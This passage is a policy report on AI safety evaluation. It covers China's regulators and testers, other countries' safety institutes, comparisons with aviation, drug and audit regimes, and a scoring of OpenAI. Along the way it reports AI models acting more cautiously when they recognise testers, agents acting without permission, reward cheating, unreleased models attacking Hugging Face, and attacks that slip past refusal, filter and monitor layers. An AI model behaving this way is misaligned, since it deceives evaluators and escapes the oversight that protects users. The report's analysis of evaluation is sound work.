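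Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that, after issuing rules on generative AI, the CAC relied on TC260's technical documents for influence instead of rushing out more binding law. Those documents increasingly address severe risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in one of them about the abuse of open models and loss of control over AI. In 2026 TC260 published 90 pages on AI agents that list 11 threats and propose eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next year or two. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) says these would cover areas including agent testing. If TC260 makes them as precise as the content standard, Chinese companies could soon face fixed pass marks for agents.

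#### CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is the closest thing China has to a regular public tester. It started its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. For 2026, it invited companies to register, planned tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The programme covers safety in areas ranging from coding models to AI smartphones.

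CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models addressed a question similar to Northgate's. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT tested 15 open models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.

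Northgate wanted fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to succeed. The two figures measure different things, since attack code is far from a completed break-in. Still, a rate of one in three suggests most of these models had little protection against this kind of misuse. They may also have passed the content assessment, which doesn't test for such misuse.

CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, so a company choosing between the 15 models can't easily find out which two to avoid. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it did name DeepSeek's R1, and found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. A filter that reads only the final answer would miss that content.

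CAICT may soon review research as well. Under measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start. They may pay an outside service centre to do the review, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The same centre can't do both reviews of a project. CAICT plans to write supporting standards and is considering opening a centre of its own. It would then write standards, sell reviews under them and test the resulting models, and the ban on doing both reviews would address only a small part of that conflict of interest.

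#### The national network

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions with its hub at Tsinghua University. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. It was set up mainly to represent China in international discussions. Northgate could invite its members to a conference but could not ask the association itself to test Heron.

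Among its members, Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the most technical skill. Its staff know how to run and adapt large models because the lab trains its own, and it maintains OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. In 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. The lab also published tests of Chinese and foreign models against that framework, using Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Its researchers helped to build PACEbench, a set of hacking exercises with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. None of the seven models they tried in 2025 got past the defences, but models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of what today's models can do.

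The laboratory's weakness as a possible judge of its competitors is that it also develops models, does commercial work and takes government support, as *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect official approval. So the laboratory, which can test for dangerous abilities, seems to lack the legal power of the regulator, which tests mostly for content.

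#### Concordia AI and the commercial firms

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a public monitoring platform. Its first version tracked models from 15 developers in China and abroad for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the platform as a response to companies' self-assessments, which follow no common method, and to one-off outside tests, which can't show a trend. A second version followed in July 2026. In August the group reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to headlines in AI Safety in China.

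Like CAICT's coding tests, this kind of monitoring is easier because Chinese developers often release their models' weights. Assessors can download a model and test it without the developer's permission, with white-box access from the first day. But they usually test it after its release, when nobody can take the weights back.

Commercial firms are harder to assess from outside. Companies such as AppInChina, which published Sabio's guide, help foreign clients prepare filings. Outside evaluation firms can also use the national standard as a reference for their tests. Getting a filing accepted is a different job from finding out what is wrong with a model, and a buyer should check which one it has hired a firm to do.

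### What the Chinese developers do themselves

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most detailed public grades. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June. The table leaves out OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all scored between Anthropic and Z.ai.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for risk assessment |
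|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. Neither had Mistral, so nationality alone doesn't explain it.

A company can get an F for risk assessment even if it ran tests, because the grade depends on things like published tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. A company gets little credit for the content tests in its Chinese filing, which it doesn't have to publish. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

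How much silence tells us depends on how likely a company would be to publish if it did test. Suppose we start with even odds that a company tests for dangerous abilities. If American developers that do so publish 90% of the time, partly because California requires it, then silence lowers the chance that a silent one tests to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If Chinese developers that test publish their results only 30% of the time, the same silence leaves a 41% chance that the company tested. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real, and a foreign reader who interprets silence the same way in both will judge the Chinese company too harshly.

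Alibaba has a safety team for its Qwen models and a separate company-wide security team. In 2025, AI Safety in China covered Alibaba's published report on its alignment work, red teaming and content screening. The index's reviewers credited the company with being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

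Z.ai also has a dedicated safety team. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company released the model in stages and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai's assessment before release therefore matters more than Northgate's, because Northgate can retest and tighten Heron's filters if problems appear after release, while Z.ai can't do that for copies on other people's computers.

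ByteDance has formed a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). It grew out of a data team, and its reported tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and grading data. Despite the department's name, this work sounds closer to the first step of the national standard than to red teaming.

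There is only limited evidence about the other companies. Moonshot had put some limits on cyber offence in its Kimi models by October 2026, and DeepSeek has worked on stopping agents from cheating to earn rewards in training. Tencent researchers co-wrote a 2026 paper on safety risks that arise during training. Baidu and MiniMax took part in drafting the standard. The Future of Life Institute does not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or MiniMax, which should not be taken as a sign of poor safety.

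Graylin's conversations in Shanghai are better evidence of what is missing than silence is. He found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, already see existing rules as a burden, and give loss of control almost no priority. These are one visitor's impressions, mostly from unnamed people at one conference. But if they are right, Chinese companies will test thoroughly for what the regulator checks and patchily for everything else.

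### The promises of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments that CAICT announced. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the pledges that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. Both sets include red teaming for severe threats, openness about what models can and can't do, and an internal structure responsible for security. The Chinese version has more on data security and a line on open-source models.

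The Seoul pledges centre on red lines, which are risk thresholds that a company promises not to cross, and on the steps it will take if it gets close. Singer suggests that the Chinese version puts less weight on red lines because the government wanted to show that it wasn't overregulating. This makes the Chinese promise weaker, because a company could spend a single afternoon attacking its own model and nobody could show that it had broken its commitment to red teaming.

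On a generous reading, some signatories have met part of their commitments. Alibaba has teams in place and has publicly described its red teaming. DeepSeek has a thinner public record and was absent when companies renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025.

The Seoul pledges are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed at the summit but had not published one two years later. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the pledges, but called compliance patchy worldwide. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

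### Is China behind, or testing for something else?

Many Western observers conclude that China lags on severe risks and on outside testing before release. The developers' grades and the Shanghai laboratory's lack of power support this view, as does CAICT's November 2025 safety report. The report ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority and left out biological and nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had spoken publicly about such risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has explained that Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red teaming of the most advanced models. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on their reporting problems to the government.

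The competing account, which contrasts China's binding state tests of content with voluntary Western tests of dangerous abilities, is accurate about China but out of date about the West. Western testing could fairly be called voluntary in 2024, but California and the European Union now require the largest developers to assess severe risks. In June 2026, within days of the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds.

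Chinese officials must approve a public chatbot before launch, but they look mainly at its content. Western law requires companies to assess dangerous abilities but lets them decide whether to release a model. Heron could meet the requirements of either system and still be dangerous.

Chinese developers argue in their defence that American limits on chip exports leave them too little computing power for safety tests. This is partly convincing for long hacking tests, which can use billions of tokens, but it doesn't explain the lack of a safety framework, which can be written without that computing power.

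Regulators may be closing the gap. In September 2026 the CAC drew attention to loss of control and AI's possible role in biological threats, and TC260 released a third version of its governance framework. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, officials may introduce different rules for open models depending on their risk. China already has an authority that companies must satisfy before launch, which is the part of an assessment system that Western governments find hardest to create. If the CAC added practice break-ins to its test questions, it could require them of every new service within months. It would need people who can run such tests, most of whom work at places like Shanghai AI Laboratory.

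### Singapore, South Korea, Japan, India and Kenya

Smaller AI sectors can't copy this arrangement, because most of the models their citizens use come from abroad. They have tried other things.

**Singapore** has concentrated on testing finished products. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which examined applications in fields such as health care and finance. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular application, so they had to create their own. They also often had to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. The pilot gave new testing firms their first customers. However, it was small, and organisations that volunteer for testing are probably more careful than average.

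**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about the same threshold as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. Such a fine would hardly matter to a large developer, so the law's effect depends more on reputation and on the country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state research centre.

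**Japan** opened its institute in February 2024 and began with guidance. Its guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things to examine, from toxic output and misinformation to data quality. The institute doesn't license models, and companies use the guide voluntarily. The guide may be the most practical help for a small Japanese company, which can give the list to an engineer who has never assessed a model.

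**India** has funded tools for responsible AI. In 2024 the government's IndiaAI Mission selected eight research projects, including work on reducing bias and auditing algorithms, and in January 2025 it announced a safety institute that would spread its work across universities and other partners. This network resembles China's and could have the same problem, because a university that builds a good test may have no right to run it on an unreleased model.

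**Kenya** has no large model developer to regulate. It was a founding member of the international network of government institutes in November 2024. It has contributed mainly through joint tests, where it can supply people who can judge answers in Kiswahili, whom the big laboratories lack.

#### What joint tests have achieved

In one of these joint exercises, led by Singapore, institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to get round safeguards. Both people and an AI model scored the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI scorer both varied between languages.

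This matters for any company that tests only in English. To repeat its 300 attacks on Heron's safeguards in ten languages, Northgate would have to make 3,000, and a reader of each language would have to check at least a sample. Northgate's eight staff can't do that, but ten institutes could each contribute one language.

A later exercise in 2025 moved on to agents, with tests for leaked information, fraud and cyberattacks. So far the exercises have mostly improved methods, by showing institutes where translations go wrong and why two teams get different scores from the same model. They were not designed to stop or delay releases, and they have not done so.

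China is not a member of the network, but the Shanghai laboratory's use of British software shows that the two sides can share tools without a treaty. Several people at the 2026 Shanghai conference told Graylin that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thinks shared test suites and a common vocabulary for incidents are more realistic than common laws. Some distrust would remain, because Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep an agreement, and a joint test of hacking ability would show each side how well the other's models attack.

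#### The shortages that recur

Access to models seems to be the hardest shortage to fix. Kenya has even less influence over a company in California than the Shanghai laboratory has over its Chinese competitors. Joint tests have avoided the problem by using open models, but this leaves out the closed models that many people use.

Tests in local languages such as Telugu are scarce because few copies would sell, so governments or universities have to pay for them. China's standard requires companies to test in every language they support, and other countries could adopt the same rule at little cost to themselves.

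Skilled assessors are scarce everywhere, and countries with small AI industries have fewer places to train them. Demand for assessors' work is also short, but this may be the easiest shortage to fix. China created demand by law, and more than a thousand services went through the process in about three years. Singapore created a little demand with a pilot. A country that buys AI for its hospitals and tax offices could create demand by buying only products that have been independently tested in the languages its citizens speak.

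## How AI assessment compares with established safety testing

A hospital's scanners, drugs and kettles have to pass safety tests that engineers and doctors developed over decades, often after people had died. A hospital that bought only independently tested AI would be treating it like these other products. Supporters of stricter AI assessment often cite the existing tests as models, so it helps to know how they work and how effective they are.

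### Five established systems

Every new airliner design needs a type certificate from a national regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the regulator first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. Engineers calculate the heaviest load the wings should ever meet in service. They then bend the wings of a full-size test aircraft to one and a half times that load, which the wings must withstand for three seconds. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke in this test at about 1.45 times the heaviest expected load, so Airbus strengthened the design.

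A drug company runs its own trials, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as Northgate's 3,000 attacks on Heron. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial before it starts, and its inspectors can compare hospital records with the data the company submits. Drug companies organise and pay for most of the tests, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough, so Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* is only half right when it contrasts drug trials with AI and says that other high-stakes industries don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks.

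Product testing is simpler than AI assessment. A manufacturer sends a toaster to UL, an American testing company, whose engineers follow a published standard. They might jam the lever, block the vents and measure how hot the casing gets. If the toaster passes, the manufacturer may print UL's mark on it, and inspectors later visit the factory to check that it still makes the same toaster. UL's mark goes on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Germany's TÜV organisations do similar work.

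A financial auditor picks a sample of the customer debts in a company's accounts and writes to those customers to ask whether they owe the money. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors by selecting some of an audit firm's past audits and checking whether the files contain enough evidence for the firm's opinion.

A penetration tester first agrees with the client which systems are in scope and whom to call if something breaks. She might then send a clerk a fake invoice, steal the clerk's password, and use it to reach the customer database through an old server. Her report describes the route and ranks the flaws. The client fixes them and she tries again.

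| System | Who authorises the tester | How long it takes | What happens on failure | What made it compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | The regulator, which can delegate checks to the manufacturer's staff | Roughly five to nine years for a new design | The manufacturer gets no certificate until it fixes the problem | A US law of 1926 that industry leaders wanted; tougher rules followed a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 |
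| Drug approval | The regulator and an ethics committee, for each trial | Several years of trials, then about a year of review | The regulator lists the problems, and the company does more work or gives up | A medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937; after thalidomide, companies also had to prove that drugs work |
| UL or TÜV testing | In the US, the workplace safety regulator; in the EU, national governments | Weeks or months | The product gets no mark, and regulators can recall products already on sale | Often only pressure from shops and insurers; the first TÜV followed a boiler explosion |
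| Financial audit | The oversight board, which registers firms and inspects the largest every year | A few months, every year | The auditor criticises the accounts; the board can fine or bar a careless auditor | The 1929 stock market crash, for audits; Enron and similar scandals, for inspections |
| Penetration test | Private bodies such as CREST, or nobody | One to several weeks, often yearly | The client fixes the flaws and the tester repeats the attack | No single event; card networks require it of many businesses that handle card data |

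In the first four systems, someone other than the company sets the rules for passing. An American AI developer writes its own danger thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. Penetration tests often have no pass mark. Of the five systems, they are the only one that is usually as short as an outside AI assessment.

### Nine dimensions, and what changed in 2026

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessment of AI with their ideal system on nine dimensions. That ideal draws on older industries but doesn't describe any of them, and financial auditors would probably fall short of parts of it too. A low rating therefore means that AI assessment is far from an ambitious goal, but it doesn't measure how far AI is behind aviation.

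The latest change came in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies behind the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

| Dimension | January 2026 | The ideal | Change by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
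| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | A standard public report, with reasons for anything removed | METR lists important evidence it couldn't publish; California will regulate the contents of some audit reports from 2029 |
| Access | Mostly what any customer gets | About what a trusted engineer gets | METR has this at Anthropic, with exceptions; four assessors have parts of it at OpenAI |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least as much as in other safety-critical industries | Some assessments now last months, but SecureBio got four business days for OpenAI's Astra |
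| Standards | A different private contract each time | Professional rules that companies have good reason to follow | Assessors published conditions for embedded work; the six companies promised internal standards for their safety controls |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | Constant checks, and findings that lapse when the model changes | Some assessors can study training from inside; automatic expiry seems to be still only a proposal |
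| Scope | Mostly the model | The whole company | METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| Scale | A few volunteers | Every leading developer | Six companies promised to hire auditors; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Independence | Depends on the company's goodwill | Access and income are safe whatever the assessor finds | Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team; access still depends on the companies |
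| Ecosystem maturity | A handful of specialists | Many public and private assessors who share methods | METR announced $71 million in new commitments; California passed laws to register auditors |

Access improved most, though mainly at two companies, and continuous monitoring improved least. Brundage and colleagues mention a small project, stampr-AI, that checks from outside whether the model behind a company's interface has changed. Readers could use a check like this to learn when an old finding no longer applies, without relying on the company to announce the change.

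Under the December timetable, the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, but their minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January. An auditor who starts promptly will have no agreed standard to check against, and the one due a month later will be the company's own. A financial auditor would be in the same position if each client wrote its own accounting rules. The early start could still help if the auditors get to criticise the draft standards.

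Governments could make more of this compulsory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, moved some deadlines in the state's new auditor laws forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside the leading companies, according to Mondaq. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would likewise embed outside evaluators in companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). *United States*, by the lawyer Tam, lists audits, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms among the ideas in federal bills, none of which has passed.

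### How the established systems fail

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but over the years it had delegated so much of the certification work that Boeing approved 96% of the parts itself.

The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had to protect the public from a design that their own employer wanted to sell. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some FAA engineers who had considered the earlier version didn't know about the change. To guard against this, Northgate's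 charter requires every approval to name the exact version.

A 2020 US law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. But American AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because Boeing needed the FAA to delegate authority to it, while no American regulator normally has to approve an AI model.

A company can also pass a safety test when its product isn't safe. In 2008, Chinese producers sold milk that had been watered down and mixed with melamine, an industrial chemical. The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen. Melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, so the milk passed, and thousands of babies ended up in hospital. A decade later, Chinese parents still distrusted local milk, including milk from producers who had done nothing wrong. An AI developer that trains its model on examples in the style of a well-known safety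 test could get a similarly misleading pass, perhaps without meaning to.

Auditors make a related mistake when they complete every step of a procedure without asking whether the accounts make sense, and the oversight board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised firms for this. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees the same problem in his field. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he says standards should take an organisation 80 or 90% of the way, and then people have to use their judgement about what the checklist leaves out.

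Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", but many people think an audit guarantees that a company's accounts contain no fraud. Accountants call this the expectations gap. Auditors also have a poor record of catching deliberate deception. Wirecard, a German payments company, passed its audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist.

AI companies may soon widen this gap. If an auditor finds that Northgate followed its own safety framework, Northgate can truthfully advertise that it passed an independent audit, and many customers will take this to mean that Heron is safe. Northgate could print the question the auditor answered next to the result, which would help the customers who read it.

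A correct finding may also have no effect. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up, and cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. The FAA can ground an aircraft, but an assessor who finds that Heron is dangerous can only write a report and rely on somebody with power over Northgate to read it.

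### Where the comparison breaks down

An airliner stays the same in the days after the FAA certifies it, but Northgate might update Heron every week. An assessment lasting 20 business days would then end with a report on a version four updates old. Assessors have reported that companies changed a model during a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

A company's bank balance also changes every day, so financial auditors test the company's controls as well as its balances, for example by checking whether two people really have to approve each large payment. An AI assessor could also check whether Northgate retests Heron after every significant change, and whether anyone can release an update without the head of assessment knowing. These checks give weaker evidence about the current Heron than testing it directly, but the evidence stays useful for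 longer.

#### No agreed failure rates

Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by flying, because it would take around three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion:

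$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

Suppose Northgate tries the same calculation. Heron's refusal training, its filter and its monitor each miss 1% of attacks, so if they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three ($0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$). But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the model may fool the filter and the monitor as well. If an attack that beats the first layer has an even chance of beating each of the others, the success rate is

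$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0025$$

or one in 400, which is 2,500 times higher. Aircraft engineers have decades of records to show how often parts fail and whether they fail together. Northgate has only its own tests, and they cover attacks that somebody at Northgate thought of.

There is also no agreement on how many failures are acceptable. Northgate needed a limit for its break-in test, so it chose 1 in 1,000. A regulator could set a limit, but it would also be guessing without better data on how attempts lead to real harm.

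#### Attackers and models that adapt

Penetration testing is a better guide than aviation for testing Heron's safeguards, because criminals look for the weakest filter, whereas a hazard like metal fatigue involves no adversary. Penetration tests and AI tests are both limited, because a foreign intelligence service with more people and time might succeed where a tester fails.

Older industries have some experience with cheating on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

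AI models can also behave differently when they recognise the tester. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. When the person seemed to work at an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, according to Krywko. The differences were small on average. The effect has become harder to spot because newer models don't write in their reasoning that they recognise the person, as older ones sometimes did.

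Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants assessors to sample models' behaviour when the models have no indication that they are being tested, the equivalent of driving the Volkswagen on the road. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, objects that checking random conversations can't reveal new problems before they happen. He is right about dangers that no user has triggered yet, which need artificial tests. But a sample of real use would show whether models behave similarly in and outside tests, the comparison that exposed Volkswagen. Northgate should run artificial tests and sample real use, with protections for its customers' privacy.

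### Would heavy rules make things worse?

Some critics of strict testing laws accept that AI needs testing but worry that a law would lock in today's poor methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules on similar grounds. It argues that the blueprint reads like a list of duties but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites", so lawmakers can't usefully require severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and audits until those prerequisites are in place.

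Rules can become outdated quickly, as computing thresholds show. Early rules relied on the computing power developers used to pre-train a model, the first stage of training and once by far the largest. Developers have since got more of their improvements from later training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, and a rule that counts only pre-training would miss both.

The other worry is that testing costs would protect large companies from competition. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs about $300,000, which is 0.06% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but 6% for one that takes in $5 million. Martin says a government that makes companies meet "14 impossibly high technical standards" before they sell anything will keep out new entrants. He recalls that British officials once told small businesses to build defences fit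 for a nation state, which they could never have afforded.

His remedy is different rules for different companies. He also says large companies often want rules, as long as their competitors have to follow them too. Around 2018, British telecoms firms asked the government to make its security requests legal requirements, because their boards wouldn't approve expensive measures that were optional.

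The cost argument is weak for the most advanced models. A developer that trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations has probably spent at least tens of millions of dollars on it, so a $300,000 audit is unlikely to keep the developer out of the market. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument would be much stronger against a law that covered every small firm building an app on someone else's model.

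The worry that laws will lock in poor testing methods is more serious, but it is mostly a reason to write them carefully. A law can settle who gets access, who decides and what the public learns, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts revise every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* takes a similar view of a proposed testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. It treats unsolved problems, such as the body's funding and independence, as requirements for the design rather than reasons to delay. Drug regulation also began with imperfect rules. From 1938 American companies had to show that a drug was safe, but they did not have to prove that it worked until after 1962.

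### Judging one company

Customers who want to judge an AI company before better rules exist can start with published ratings, then score the company themselves.

#### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's staff chose nine companies to rate and 37 indicators in six areas, then collected evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and could weight the indicators in each area however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

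Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 out of 4.3, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The weakest area was existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above D+ in that area.

The reviewers also found two gaps that matter more to a tester than the ranking. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index, and almost none had let independent experts properly review their safety evaluations. A human uplift trial compares two groups of people attempting a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, one with the model's help and one without.

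The index is useful for comparing what companies disclose. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It left out some important subjects, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because companies disclose so little about them. The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face.

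#### Maturity models

Unlike an index, which compares companies, a maturity model describes how far one company has progressed from improvising to doing something reliably. One published framework for assessing AI from outside contains a maturity matrix, a table of good practice for each stage from design to deployment. The assessor rates the process the company followed and the quality of its results. The framework also includes interview questions for each person responsible and a template for a report with recommendations.

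The best part of the idea is that it separates process from outcome, because a company can document its process well and still build a dangerous model, or build a safe model without knowing why it is safe.

Safety engineers use a similar five-level scale for an organisation's culture. At the lowest level, "pathological", people deny problems and blame whoever reports them. The next three levels are "reactive", "bureaucratic" and "proactive". At the highest, "generative", staff look for hidden faults before anything goes wrong. A company that publishes long policies and investigates only after an accident might be between reactive and bureaucratic, but an assessor would have to talk to its staff to know.

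#### A worked example: OpenAI

OpenAI publishes more than most companies and has had a well-documented bad year, so it makes a good example. The scale for its processes, made up for this exercise, runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: there is no public sign of the process.
- 1: the company improvises, or has a rule but little public evidence that it follows it.
- 2: the company has a regular process and has published evidence of using it.
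- 3: an outsider with non-public access has also confirmed that the process works for current models.

The outcome gets a word instead of a number, because public evidence is too thin for anything finer.

| Activity | Process | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 2 | Fairly good | GPT-5.5's system card covers tests from virology questions to 15 simulated networks, and outside testers added their own; there was no human uplift trial |
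| Testing safeguards | 2 | Mixed | OpenAI pays outsiders to find ways past its biology safeguards; SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts |
| Checking models before staff use them | 1 | Poor | Outside tests finished after a period of broad internal use; unreleased models attacked Hugging Face; a rule announced in November requires earlier review |
| Deciding on release | 2 | Mixed | A written framework guides decisions, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra; leaders can overrule the safety advisers |
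| Watching for misuse after release | 2 | Unknown | OpenAI regularly reports on misuse it has stopped, but outsiders can't see what it missed |
| Handling incidents | 1 | Mixed | OpenAI invited METR to investigate and warned more than 100 organisations, but it limited METR's questions |
| Admitting outside assessors | 1 | Too early to say | Four assessors have agreements, with different terms for each; SecureBio had very little time with Astra |
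| Letting staff raise concerns | 1 | Disputed | OpenAI is one of two companies in the index with a public whistleblowing policy; it dismissed three safety researchers in October |

OpenAI gets no 3. It came close with the outside review of its gpt-oss experiment, but that was one review of an older model.

The average process mark, 1.5, is the least useful number here because it hides how much OpenAI's performance varies. OpenAI does best at testing models it is about to sell and worst at controlling models that only its staff use, where its most serious known failure began. The 90% pass mark in China's standard can similarly hide a complete failure on one risk.

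Several marks are debatable. A stricter scorer might give the release process a 1, because the November rules are vague about the advisers' role. Two people should score a company separately, discuss the rows where they differ, and date the result. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the state proves that in court, some of these marks will look too generous.

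Someone scoring OpenAI from public documents can't see how well it guards its model weights, which tests it ran but never published, how often staff dismissed a monitor's alert, or whether a tester softened a report because a launch was close. OpenAI also chooses most of what these documents include. A more secretive company might score better on outcomes because fewer of its failures are public.

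A large customer can ask for some of the missing evidence before signing a contract:

1. The last approval for the model on offer, with the exact version and the list of unfinished tests.
2. The names of all outside assessors the company hired in the past year, including any whose results it hasn't quoted.
3. A random sample of monitor alerts from the past three months, with customers' details removed, and what staff did about each.
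4. An hour with one of the testers, without a manager in the room.
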